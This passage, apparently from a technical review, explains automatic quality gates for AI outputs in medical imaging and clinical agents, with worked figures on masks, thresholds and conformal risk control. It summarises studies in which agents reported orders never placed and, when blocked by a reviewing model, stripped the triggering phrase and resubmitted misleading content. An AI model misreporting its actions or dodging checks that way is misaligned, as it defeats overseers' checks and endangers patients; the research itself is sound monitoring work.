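In the first demonstration, the researchers retrained a simple model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over 11 rounds. They used data from 20,336 patients at one hospital and reserved 4,067 of those patients as the fixed set. The first six rounds used ordinary data, and AEGIS approved every version without raising an alarm. The researchers designed the other five rounds to provoke particular responses. In one, they distorted the data of 100 patients, and AEGIS approved the new version but raised an alarm about the current one.

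That approval appears to contradict the paper's own rules. In the previous round, AEGIS had sent a version to clinicians because its sensitivity, 0.702, was more than 0.015 below the reference value of 0.723. It then approved a version with an even lower sensitivity, 0.697. Under the same rules, AEGIS recommends closer monitoring when 30% to 70% of the input features have changed and raises an alarm above 90%, but a change in 80% of them triggers neither response by itself.

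In the last round, the researchers added heavy noise to the data and reversed 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones. The new version, trained on this batch, reached a sensitivity of only 0.428 on the fixed set, and AEGIS rejected it. This decision was sound because the fixed set still had correct labels. The alarm about the current model is harder to interpret. If about 9% of the patients had sepsis, as in the initial training data, even a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 6% against the reversed labels. The changed inputs would also have set off the alarm, so it could not show whether the model, the data or the labels were at fault. Afdideh and colleagues say that experts must check new labels before AEGIS uses them, which brings back the problem of scarcity.

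The second demonstration used brain tumour scans with expert-checked masks and no artificial distortions. The researchers added scans from before surgery to a model that had learned from scans after treatment. The average Dice score on new batches rose as high as 0.93, while the score on the fixed set of 200 patients fell from 0.742 to 0.698. A monitor that scored only new patients would have reported steady improvement. AEGIS rejected these later versions of the model because they did worse than the approved one on the fixed set.

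Its alarms in this demonstration were less convincing. One sounded because the average Dice score fell from 0.748 in one batch to 0.745 in the next. With about 200 patients in each batch and a standard deviation of about 0.3 between patients, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05. Afdideh and colleagues recommend a statistical test for samples of fewer than about 500 patients but did not use one here. The test that Dolin and colleagues propose would not have raised this alarm.

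## How does an automatic check decide to accept or reject an output?

An automatic check examines each output before the next program reads it. The check tests for properties that a correct output should have, because it has no correct answer to compare the output with.

For the heart mask, a gate might go through four steps:

1. Identify the artifact, including the scan it came from, the model version and the exact file.
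2. Run each predicate and note whether the mask passes, fails or is not evaluable.
3. Combine the results with a fixed rule.
4. Accept the mask, reject it or send it to a person.

The first step prevents the mistake in Azarang's software case, where fourteen evidence records did not identify the system they described. A gate can identify a file by its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If even one voxel changes, the checksum changes too.

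The simplest rule for the third step is to accept the mask only if it passes every predicate. If it fails, the gate's response can depend on which predicate failed. A mask that belongs to another patient is useless, so the gate should reject it. A very large ventricle may be a segmentation error or a sign of disease, so a person should look at it.

Some programs also repair masks. *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis* (Mariscal-Harana, Asher and colleagues, 2023) describes a heart-scan pipeline that deletes marked regions outside the heart and flags harder problems for a clinician. The model it uses is now old. A repaired mask differs from the one already checked, so a gate should run every check again.

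### What a predicate can test

Identity and format predicates check, for example, that a mask has the same dimensions as its scan and the correct voxel size. Format errors can be hard to see in the results. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* (Full, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2025) used heart scans with slices 6 mm thick and a spacing of 10 mm. A program that multiplied by the thickness instead of the spacing would make every volume 40% too small. The ejection fraction is a ratio of volumes, so it would still be correct, and a check on it would miss the error.

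Geometric predicates test a mask's shape and position. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues built a program that looks for unmarked slices between marked ones and for parts disconnected from the heart. It would find the missing slice in the heart example if the slice lay in the middle of the ventricle, but not if the mask stopped one slice early.

*OpenBrain* (2026), a public research collection of 35,838 brain scans on which an AI model has labelled the regions of the brain, gives exact formulas for seven checks. One measures how much of the labelling "leaks" out of the brain, whose outline comes from a separate program:

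leakage = labelled voxels outside the brain / all labelled voxels

If the model labels a million voxels and 20,000 of them lie outside the outline, the leakage is 2%. The formula detects only labels outside the outline, so a labelling that misses half the brain can have no leakage. When no voxel has a label, the formula uses 1 as the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an empty labelling gets a leakage of 0, the best possible value.

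Predicates for physiological plausibility ask whether a measurement could come from a real patient. OpenBrain compares the volume of each brain region with the same region's volume in other scans from the same dataset. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of those volumes lie, the limits are

lower limit = Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

upper limit = Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

For a region with quartiles of 3.0 and 3.6 mL, the limits are 2.1 and 4.5 mL. The check counts how many of the 96 regions have a volume outside their limits. Counting makes more sense than rejecting a scan for a single outlier, because about half of all good scans would have at least one. This estimate assumes that the regions are independent and that volumes follow a normal distribution, in which case about 0.7% fall outside the limits.

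These limits come from the AI model's own measurements, so if the model makes a region 20% too small in every scan, the limits shift too and the check misses the error. The comparison group also matters. Datasets with fewer than 30 scans are too small to have their own limits, so OpenBrain uses limits calculated from all datasets combined. In these small datasets, 33% of scans received the best reliability grade, compared with 24% in the larger ones.

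A predicate can also compare the artifact with a second source. OpenBrain has three models of different designs label each scan and measures how well they agree. To keep large, easy regions from hiding a failure in a small one, it uses the 25th-percentile Dice score across all comparisons instead of the average. As with AI judges, agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. For extracted text, the second source might be structured data. If a model reads "Father has type 2 diabetes" as the patient's own diagnosis, the result is well-formed and plausible, but a check could flag it if the patient's medication list contains no diabetes drugs and his HbA1c is normal.

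### Estimating a Dice score without a reference

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) proposed a way to estimate a new mask's Dice score when no expert has drawn a reference for it. The method trains a small model on the new mask as if it were correct, then tests that model on older scans that have reference masks. If the new mask is good, the small model should do well on at least some of them.

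Robinson and colleagues used a variant of this method in their 2019 study of UK Biobank heart scans. Their program used 100 reference scans with expert-verified masks. It shifted and stretched each reference scan until it matched the new scan, applied the same deformation to the reference mask, and computed the Dice score between the result and the AI's mask. They reasoned that a good mask should match at least one similar heart, so they used the highest of the 100 scores as the estimate of the mask's quality. The procedure took 11 minutes per scan.

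Robinson and colleagues classified masks with a score below 0.7 as poor, a limit they called somewhat arbitrary. In a test on 4,805 masks of deliberately varied quality, their method identified 443 of the 589 poor ones. It would accept the faulty heart mask, which has a Dice score of about 0.95. A stricter limit would not help much, because the missing slice lowers the score by only 0.05, while the method's estimates of the left ventricle score were off by an average of 0.08 on masks from a neural network of that time.

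*ConfIC-RCA* (2025) is a later version that needs no additional model training and gives a range that contains the true score with a chosen probability. A gate could accept a mask only if the lower end of that range is above the limit, so that uncertain cases go to a person.

### Comparing the two ventricles

The right ventricle pumps blood through the lungs to the left side of the heart, and the left ventricle pumps it to the rest of the body. In a normal heart, both therefore eject about the same volume per beat, known as the stroke volume. A predicate can compare the two:

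difference = |left stroke volume − right stroke volume| / right stroke volume

In the example patient, both ventricles eject 70 mL. With the slice missing from the end-systolic mask, the measured left stroke volume is 200 − 118 = 82 mL. The difference is 12 mL, or 17% of the right stroke volume, so a gate with an illustrative limit of 15% rejects the mask. Dividing by the left stroke volume instead would give 14.6%, and the mask would pass. The rule therefore has to specify the denominator as well as the limit.

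A failed check does not show which mask is wrong, because the comparison uses two masks of each ventricle. Errors can also cancel. If the model leaves 12 mL out of both end-systolic masks, both stroke volumes rise to 82 mL and the difference is zero.

The two ventricles eject unequal volumes if a valve leaks or blood passes through an abnormal opening, called a shunt. *The right ventricle in focus*, a review of heart imaging, shows a patient with a shunt whose left and right stroke volumes were 71.6 and 141.5 mL. The difference is 49%, so the gate would reject even perfect masks. Separate measurements of blood flow in the aorta and the pulmonary artery gave 78.9 and 130.5 mL, which confirmed that the imbalance was real. A gate could skip the comparison for patients with a known shunt or leaking valve. But if it gets that information from a diagnosis that another model extracted, it depends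 on another artifact that may be wrong.

Stroke volumes also vary because of measurement error. In *Diabetes is an independent predictor of right ventricular dysfunction*, a physician outlined both ventricles by hand, and the two stroke volumes were within 10% of each other. *Short axis versus axial Cine SSFP MR imaging* found much more variation in 27 people without shunts or valve disease. Their right stroke volume, measured on the usual heart slices, could differ from pulmonary artery flow by 31 mL in one direction or 23 mL in the other. These limits normally cover 95% of people. The study compared the ventricle with a flow measurement, not with the other ventricle, but a 12 mL error would be hard to distinguish from variation of that size.

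### When a measurement is missing

Suppose the model returns an empty mask for the right ventricle and the program records its stroke volume as missing. In many programming languages, comparing a missing number with a limit returns "false". The rule "reject if the difference between the stroke volumes is greater than 15%" would then accept the faulty left mask, while "accept only if the difference is 15% or less" would stop it. The two rules are equivalent whenever both volumes exist, so a test on complete data would not reveal the problem. A clearer solution is to give the predicate a third result, *not evaluable*, and never count it as a pass.

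Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, found this problem in archived radiotherapy records from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Two experimental programs had sorted AI contours of organs into those that could pass and those that needed human review. The share that passes is the *coverage*:

coverage = artifacts accepted without human review / all artifacts

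The programs had learned from labels that marked a contour as risky if, for example, its radiation dose differed by more than 20% from the dose for a clinician's contour. An empty contour has no dose to compare, so it could not exceed this limit. All 1,167 empty contours were therefore labelled as not risky, and both programs accepted them all, even though the clinicians' contours showed that the organs were there.

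About three-quarters of the accepted contours were empty. If the programs had sent these to a person, their coverage would have fallen from 38% and 39% to 9%. Excluding the empty contours from the calculation gives a coverage of 13%, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which artifacts it includes.

In a second experiment, Moon and colleagues trained a program on public data and tested it on 5,981 contours from 100 patients, most of which they had altered on purpose. The program accepted all 544 contours that could not be evaluated, nearly all of which had been deliberately emptied. It gave the empty contours some of its lowest risk scores, so a stricter limit would not have solved the problem. In the data used to set the limit, any limit strict enough to reject every empty contour also rejected all the others. A rule that sent every contour with missing measurements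 to a person solved the problem. The share of contours accepted fell from 26% to 17%, and the program still accepted all 1,034 complete contours it had accepted before.

Measurements can also be missing for a correct contour. When the researchers deleted the dose values of 218 correct contours, the program still accepted 133 of them. Those acceptances happened to be right, but the program lacked the evidence for them.

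The Mayo records show that missing values can account for most of a program's apparent success, but not how often this happens in practice. They include each organ four times, at different stages of the segmentation model's training, and some contours came from a barely trained model. The researchers did not reopen the masks to find out why they were empty, and no clinician had checked the risk labels. OpenBrain avoids the problem of missing values by excluding any scan for which one of its seven checks is incomplete.

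### Combining many predicates

Each added predicate may catch more errors, but it also adds false rejects. If ten predicates each independently reject 1% of sound artifacts, a gate that requires an artifact to pass all ten will reject 9.6% of sound artifacts (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The figure is lower if the predicates tend to reject the same ones.

Wrong masks are usually rare, so these false rejects can easily outnumber them. In *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements*, an older AI program failed on 1.0% of 5,316 heart scans and made segmentation errors on another 1.7%. At those rates, 270 of every 10,000 masks are wrong and 9,730 are sound. The gate with ten predicates stops about 930 of the sound masks, so even if it catches all 270 wrong ones, more than three-quarters of the masks it sends to a reviewer are sound. The outright failures came almost entirely from poor images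 and congenital heart disease, such as a hole between the ventricles. The comparison of stroke volumes is unreliable in patients with such a hole, so it works worst in a group whose masks are especially likely to be wrong.

OpenBrain combines its seven checks into a score instead of requiring a pass on each. For every check, it ranks a scan against the others on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and then it averages the ranks:

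R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7

An average can hide a serious failure. A scan with the worst leakage in the collection and middling results on the other six checks has an R of (1 + 6 × 0.5) / 7, or 0.57. A scan that ranks slightly worse than average on every check, at 0.6, counts as riskier. OpenBrain publishes all seven results, so users can apply their own rules. It also requires the labels to cover enough of the brain, whatever the scan's average.

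The quarter of scans with the highest R receive the grade "flagged". This grade is relative, so a quarter of the collection would be flagged whether the labellings were all excellent or all useless. The developers tested the score on three outside collections. Keeping only the lowest-risk quarter of each raised the average Dice score by 1.3, 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. Only the collection with the 1.5-point gain had hand-made labels, and its lowest-risk quarter contained just 25 scans.

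The score was more useful for avoiding the worst scans. Models trained on 1,000 high-risk scans scored 23 to 25 points lower than models trained on 1,000 random ones, although the two sets also came from different mixtures of datasets. The developers intend the collection for research, not clinical decisions.

### Choosing a limit

A stricter limit rejects more wrong artifacts but also more sound ones. Suppose that with sound masks, the signed difference between the stroke volumes has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that a missing slice adds 17 points to the difference. If the differences are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

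| Limit | Sound masks stopped | Masks with a missing slice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 19% |
| 15% | 6% | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 65% |

The 15% limit rejects the example patient's mask but accepts 40% of masks with the same fault, because measurement variation hides part of the error in those patients. The best limit depends on how much harm a wrong measurement does and how many masks people have time to review.

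In the German study, Full and colleagues based their limits on statistical convention, practical considerations and physiology. For example, they flagged a participant if the difference in stroke volumes was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the median for that sex, or if the ventricle's fullest and emptiest moments were fewer than six frames apart in the 25-frame video. The limits flagged 5,082 of 29,609 participants (17%), and an expert then looked at their images. The expert kept 2,372 of the flagged participants (47%), so those flags took reviewing time without leading to an exclusion. The number of false accepts is unknown because nobody systematically reviewed the other 24,527 participants.

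Another approach sets the acceptance threshold according to how much risk clinicians will tolerate. In *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero use a test set with known correct masks. They first choose the minimum acceptable Dice score, such as 0.7. They then choose the threshold for the model's certainty that accepts the most good masks while keeping accepted poor masks to no more than, say, 5% of all masks.

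In one of their examples, the gate uses this limit to accept good masks amounting to at least 27% of the total, and sends up to 68% to an expert. The tolerated 5% is a share of all masks, including those that people review. Up to 5 of every 32 accepted masks, or 16%, could therefore be poor. A hospital that wants at most 5% of accepted masks to be poor needs a stricter limit. The method can also show that a gate is not worth using. For pancreatic tumours, most of the systems tested could not guarantee accepting as many good masks as the poor ones they were allowed to accept.

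### Conformal risk control

A limit can meet its target on a small test set by luck. Conformal risk control corrects for this by adding one imaginary failure. For each possible limit, the hospital counts the false accepts among n calibration cases, for which it knows the correct answers. It then picks the least strict limit that satisfies

(false accepts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

With 100 cases and a tolerated rate of 5%, the test allows four false accepts, because (4 + 1) / (100 + 1) is just under 5%. With fewer than 19 cases at the same rate, even a limit with no false accepts fails the test, so the gate has to send everything to a person.

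*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) uses the same rule with a different measure of failure. Its software leaves the mask unchanged and highlights pixels that a reviewer should check. The formula replaces the count of false accepts with a loss for each image, which is the share of wrong pixels that the software fails to highlight.

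For the guarantee to hold, the calibration cases and the new cases must come from the same population, as if all had been drawn at random. The loss must have a known maximum, and making the limit stricter must never increase the loss. The developers must also fix the model, the risk score and the list of possible limits before they look at the calibration cases. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over many calibrations and new cases. A particular patient's mask may still be wrong, and a particular calibration may miss the target.

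A check can also meet its average target while missing too many errors in one part of the image. Paul and colleagues allowed the software to miss 20% of the wrong pixels on average. With one limit for the whole image, it met this target overall but missed 32% of the errors far from the mask's edge in skin images and 36% in breast ultrasound. These are the errors a reviewer who follows the outline is least likely to notice. Using separate limits for pixels near the edge and far from it reduced these figures to 19% and 21%, but increased the area to review by 1.6 percentage points of the image for skin and 4.9 for ultrasound.

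When the researchers applied the limits for skin images to a collection from elsewhere, the software missed more errors than the target allowed, both near the edge and far from it. Recalibrating with 100 images from the new collection brought the average back below the target. A hospital that buys a gate with preset limits would therefore need its own expert-checked cases to recalibrate it, and would have to do so again whenever the segmentation model changes.

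## Which errors do automatic checks catch, and which do they pass?

To measure how many errors a gate catches, researchers need artifacts they know are wrong. They can insert errors into correct artifacts, or collect errors that AI models made on their own and work out the right answers. Inserted errors are easier to count, but they may also be easier to detect than real model errors.

### Errors inserted on purpose

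In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested checks on language-model agents that look up data and place orders in a simulated patient record. She took 193 correct runs, made 416 copies with one error each, and ran three kinds of check on the copies. The first, the benchmark's own grader, compares orders and answers with known solutions. The second, a program with fixed rules, checks for the right patient, a correct dose, the required blood tests, and agreement between what the agent reported and what it did. The third uses six open language models as judges, and the table shows their majority verdict.

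| Inserted error | Runs | Grader | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Blood result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required blood result never looked up | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
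| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required blood result, because the order was still correct. A hospital couldn't use such a grader, because the grader needs the right answer in advance. The rules and the judges don't need the answer, and together they caught 97% of the errors. The rules contain no test for codes, but the judges caught every wrong code. The table implies that the dozen or so errors that both missed were all false reports of a value in the record.

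Judges had trouble flagging false values even when they had access to the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge identified the contradiction but passed the run anyway. Medical training didn't necessarily help. The one medically trained judge missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five missed none.

The judges needed the source data to tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and about the same share of faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data that the record returned, they flagged 7% of correct runs and far more of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered their detection rate for false values by 18 percentage points.

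The 97% is probably optimistic for a real hospital. The tasks were short, each faulty run had a single error, and the same researcher designed the rules and the errors. Runs counted as correct only if they passed the rules, so the test couldn't measure how often the rules raise false alarms. The judges did raise some false alarms, and these matter when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real one.

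The rules also flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the blood result that justified this.

### A verified explanation of a wrong prediction

A check that only has to compare stored fields can reach a perfect detection rate. Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Reasoning*, studied a model that uses MR scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to predict a chemical change in the tumour's DNA that affects how well chemotherapy works. For each of 331 patients, their software stored the five image measurements that most influenced the prediction. Any statement about the prediction has to cite one of these 1,655 records. A verifier checks that the patient, type of scan, tumour region and other details match the record. It also rejects statements that present a prediction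 as a confirmed laboratory result.

The researchers tested the verifier on 6,620 structured claims. A quarter were correct, and the rest contained one, two or three inserted violations. The verifier identified every violation and raised no false alarms. This shows the code works as intended, but the task was easy for software because most of the violations changed fields that the verifier compares.

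The prediction model did little better than chance. It was wrong for 150 of the 331 patients, and the verifier was just as exact for those patients as for the others. One patient had the chemical change, but the model put the probability at 29%, and claims about the measurements behind that prediction could still pass every test.

A description of a measurement can pass verification and still mislead, because the software calls a value "low" or "high" by comparing it with patients from another hospital's collection. When Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova recalculated the limits for these labels from the new patients, the label for a typical brightness measurement stayed the same in only about a quarter of those patients. Brightness measurements made up more than a fifth of the stored records.

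### When the agent makes the mistake itself

Checks worked much less well against errors that agents made on their own. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents write radiology documentation for 48 invented cases. For 43 of these cases, the agents also worked on a second version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent attempted every version three times: once with only ordinary access permissions, once with 11 fixed rules added, and once with the rules plus a language model that reviewed each entry before the system saved it.

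With permissions only, 19.4% of attempts contained a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care. With the rules added, the figure was 16.7%, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 6.1 percentage points fewer to 0.5 more). With both the rules and the reviewing model, it was 13.2%, a clearer reduction of 6.2 points from permissions only (3.0 to 9.5). These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are averages over six agents. No single agent's results were precise enough to show an effect.

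The two layers together prevented about a third of the errors, whereas a similar combination caught 97% in Ghafouri's test. The studies measured different things, but the type of error probably explains much of the gap. Most of the errors inserted in Ghafouri's test contradicted the record or broke a procedure, but the misleading letter was itself part of the record. The rules can check that a cited document exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, and the letter passes all three checks. In the misleading versions, 58% of the agents' seriously wrong statements cited the altered document. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a much stronger reviewing model with two of the agents, and it did not reduce errors further.

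Catching an error also didn't always lead to a fix. When the system blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise its work. In 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, a high-severity error remained at the end. Some agents removed only the phrase that triggered the block and submitted the misleading content again.

With the rules alone, 64% of blocks were unnecessary, and with both layers, 68% were. The study found no drop in completed tasks because agents could revise and continue. If a pipeline sent every block to a person, about two in three reviews would find nothing wrong. The cases were synthetic and in German, so the percentages don't show how often agents make such errors in real hospitals.

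### Whole slices missing from a mask

Some real segmentation errors closely resemble the missing slice in the heart example. Wang (2026), in *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice*, examined a model that segments CT scans one slice at a time. Its developers had adapted it from MR scans without using expert CT masks. In 120 new patients, it marked less than a tenth of the spleen's area on each of 773 slices, though it often segmented the neighbouring slices well.

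To check a mask's quality, the developers' software generates an artificial scan from it, segments that scan, and compares the second mask with the first. If they match, the slice passes. But if the first mask wrongly omits the spleen, the artificial scan and the second mask will usually omit it too, so the masks match and the slice passes despite the error.

In 618 of the 702 slices where the first mask contained no spleen, the second mask contained none either. In the other 84, the second mask contained some spleen, but the check ignored it because it scored only organs present in the first mask. The check passed 83% of the lost slices, compared with 92% of ordinary slices. Wang changed the check to score organs present in either mask. This lowered the pass rate for lost slices to 69%, but comparing the masks cannot reveal an organ missing from both.

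The usual Dice score for a whole organ doesn't reveal the pattern either. If a mask marks nothing outside the organ and misses a fraction f of its volume, then

Dice = 2(1 − f) / (2 − f)

The Dice score reflects how much a mask misses but not where. Suppose a spleen covers 20 slices of equal area. A mask that omits four whole slices and one that trims a fifth from every slice both score 0.89. Averaging the Dice scores of the separate slices distinguishes them, giving 0.80 for the first mask and 0.89 for the second. This average requires an expert mask, but a developer could easily report it alongside the usual score.

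Wang also tried checks that don't use the round trip. A rule that flags an empty slice between two marked ones caught 42% of the lost slices. Nearly all the rest lay before the first marked slice or after the last, where nothing in the mask shows that the organ continues. Another program, which compared masks with the real scan, gave most lost slices a low score but tended to score good slices even lower, so its scores couldn't be used to tell them apart.

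The spleen rates come from one family of models, and a hospital would hopefully not install a model that misses at least 30% of the spleen in 30% of patients, as this one did. The weakness of the round-trip check is more general, and a monitor has the same weakness if it uses the same faulty mask as the pipeline.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing a mask with the output of other models avoids this problem only if those models make different mistakes. Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (*In search of truth*, 2026) ran six open segmentation models on 18 chest CT scans from four patients. They had no expert masks, so they compared each model's mask with the region that all the models had marked, and then inspected the disagreements.

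All six models agreed closely on the lungs, with Dice scores above 0.95. On the ribs and vertebrae, four of them made obvious errors, such as including part of a neighbouring vertebra or merging several into one. Developers had trained all four on the same public dataset, whose vertebra labels have known faults. The other two models, CADS and MOOSE, made no drastic errors on the vertebrae. The CADS developers had refined the labels in that dataset before training on it, and the MOOSE developers had used different data.

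In a majority vote, the four faulty models could outvote the two better ones. They didn't here because their errors differed in detail, so the comparison exposed them. If all six models had made the same error, the comparison would have shown perfect agreement. Shared training data can greatly increase the number of errors that models have in common. If two models are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 scans, both will be wrong on about 25 scans if their errors are independent, and on 500 if their errors coincide completely.

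A mask can be correct even when models disagree about it. CADS marks a more compact heart than the other models, without the large vessels they include. A gate that required agreement would reject good masks because the developers had defined the organ differently.

The study can't show which model is best, because the lead developer of MOOSE had chosen the scans to demonstrate that model, and CADS had been trained on thousands of scans from the same screening trial. Giebeler and colleagues present the comparison as a first test of their method and plan to repeat it on a larger and more varied sample.

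### A check designed for other data

Some checks contribute almost nothing because they test for the wrong kind of fault. *VLM-in-the-Loop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) added quality control to software that turns paper electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into digital signals. The study processed 428 scanned pages with 5,080 traces. A quick statistical screen was meant to settle the clear cases, but it settled only two traces. Checks of the heartbeat's shape and timing settled 76.9%, and the remaining 23.1% went to an AI model that can read images.

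The screen used standard measures designed for digitally recorded signals, which proved unsuitable for faults that arise when software traces a line on paper. The percentages show only how often each check determined the decision, not whether the decision was right.

A separate test gives some idea of accuracy by comparing 200 recordings with their original digital signals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, recordings that passed had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the original, and those rated borderline averaged 0.25. Li and colleagues rated 98% of the results from the 428 clinical pages "Excellent", but this grade depends on how little the trace jitters, and a smooth trace may still have the wrong shape.

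### How a gate changes the data that pass

Automatic checks also determine which patients and images remain in a dataset. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues studied this with microscope slides of tissue in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026). Pathology software cuts a digital slide into thousands of small tiles, and quality rules remove tiles that show empty glass, folds, blur or pen marks.

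In one experiment, a model distinguished tumour slides from normal ones using 4,000 tiles per slide. When the researchers left out tiles with too much empty background, the model's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random tumour slide above a random normal one, rose from 0.758 to 0.839. In another experiment, on lung tissue, rejecting every tile with any visible defect removed about 43% of the tiles but changed accuracy only slightly when the training sets were the same size.

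In the first experiment, Parreño Centeno and colleagues kept the comparison fair by testing all the rules on the same 244 slides, which had 4,000 tiles left under both the original selection method and the strictest rule. These included 110 of the 111 tumour slides but only 134 of the 159 normal slides, so the share of tumour slides rose from 41% to 45%. The results don't describe the 26 slides that dropped out.

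The comparison of stroke volumes could distort a heart database much more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a shunt, and the check accepts 20% of their masks and 94% of everyone else's. If nobody reviews the rejected masks, the share of patients in the database with a shunt falls from 5% to about 1%. The remaining ejection fractions may be accurate, but researchers can no longer use the database to study people with shunts.

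The data that pass may also train the next model. Parreño Centeno and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a colour filter removed fat and lung tissue from the training data of a defect detector, which then raised more false alarms on normal tissue. The spleen model's filter instead let bad slices through. Of 92 lost slices in the model's CT training data, 79 passed the round trip, so the model learned that these parts of the spleen were background. After this training, lost slices in Wang's 120 patients rose from 773 to 941, while the average Dice score over four organs improved by 0.009.

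### Should a person inspect every output?

Someone scrolling through the CT scans would probably notice a spleen that disappears for several slices. Radiologists in the cortical dysplasia study similarly found segmentation faults that the automated quality control had left in.

People are less reliable when the error is small, as in the older brain tumour study, or when the image is ambiguous. The expert who reviewed the chest scans for Giebeler and colleagues could not decide whether MOOSE or CADS had outlined the vertebrae more accurately, because the slices were too thick. Eminovic and colleagues also warn that wrong AI output can mislead the people who review it. Software is clearly better than people at comparing thousands of stored values.

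Supporters of targeted checks can point out that gross failures are rare and tend to occur in recognisable situations. Poor images and heart defects, for example, were behind most outright failures of the older heart-scan program. At that program's failure rate of 1%, inspecting 10,000 masks for one minute each would take 167 hours and find about 100 failures. Inspecting only the poor images and the patients with known heart defects would find most of these failures in much less time. Eminovic and colleagues make a similar argument for agents, suggesting that people concentrate on what the rules can't verify, such as statements on which two sources disagree.

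However, this plan can miss subtler errors. The same program makes about 170 segmentation errors in every 10,000 scans, and these won't necessarily occur in the patients a hospital picks for inspection. The missing slice in the heart example isn't a gross failure by most definitions. Targeted inspection is still the better use of limited time in a large pipeline, but only if someone also checks a random sample of the accepted outputs. Reviewing every case is easier to justify where one wrong output could cause serious harm, as with a radiotherapy contour.

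### Estimating false accepts from a sample

Suppose a hospital draws 300 accepted masks at random, an expert checks them against the scans, and none is wrong. This doesn't prove that the gate makes no false accepts. If a share p of all accepted masks is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among the 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this chance is 4.9%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the accepted masks are wrong. If it accepts 10,000 masks a year, up to 100 of them could still be wrong. A quick approximation for any sample without an error is

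upper limit = 3 / number checked

The expert would have to check about 3,000 masks without finding an error to lower the upper limit to 0.1%. If the expert finds one error among 300 masks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit also depends on how many wrong masks the expert notices. If the expert notices only 80% of them and finds none in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.25%. The 300 masks should come from different patients, because 300 slices from four patients would reveal little about other patients.

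A gate can miss a large share of errors even when few of the masks it accepts are wrong. For example, if 270 of 10,000 masks are wrong and the gate accepts 8,800 sound masks and 70 wrong ones, only 0.8% of the accepted masks are wrong, but the gate has missed 26% of the errors. A sample of 300 accepted masks would contain no errors about one time in eleven.

The overall error rate can also be low when the rate in a small group is high. If 30 of the 300 masks came from patients with congenital heart disease and all 30 were sound, the error rate in that group could still be almost 10%. A hospital that worries about these patients should sample more of them and weight the results by each group's true size. It should also include empty masks and masks with missing measurements if the gate accepts any. When the segmentation model or the gate changes, the hospital needs a new sample.

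## What must the record of each decision contain?

Suppose the segmentation model has again left the last slice out of the end-systolic heart mask. This time the hospital has set the limit for the difference between the two stroke volumes at 20% instead of 15%. The 12 mL difference is 17.1% of the right stroke volume, so the gate accepts the mask. The gate could store any of three records of this decision.

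The shortest record is the word "accepted" with a date, which shows that the gate ran but not what it tested. A longer record adds an overall score, such as 0.93 out of 1. The score helps to rank masks, but it doesn't show where a mask is weak. If the score is the average of five checks, 0.93 could mean that all five scored 0.93, or that four scored 1 and one scored 0.65.

The third record is a *per-predicate trace*, the stored result of every predicate for one artifact, with the observed value and the limit. Its first part identifies the mask and the software. (The identifiers and most of the limits below are illustrative.)

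| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Left ventricle, end-systolic mask, with the file's checksum |
| Inputs | Scan 20817, frame 11, with its checksum |
| Artifacts used for comparison | End-diastolic left mask and both right masks, with their checksums |
| Software | Segmentation model 4.2, gate 1.7, list of limits 12 |
| Time of decision | 14 May 2026, 09:12 |
| Combining rule | Accept if every required predicate passes |
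| Decision | Accepted |
| Override | None |
| Consumers | Ejection-fraction program 3.0 (result 5521); trial screener 2.4 (read result 5521) |

The second part has one row for each predicate.

| Predicate | Observed value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimensions as the scan | 256 × 256 × 12 | 256 × 256 × 12 | Pass |
| Empty slices between marked ones | 0 | 0 | Pass |
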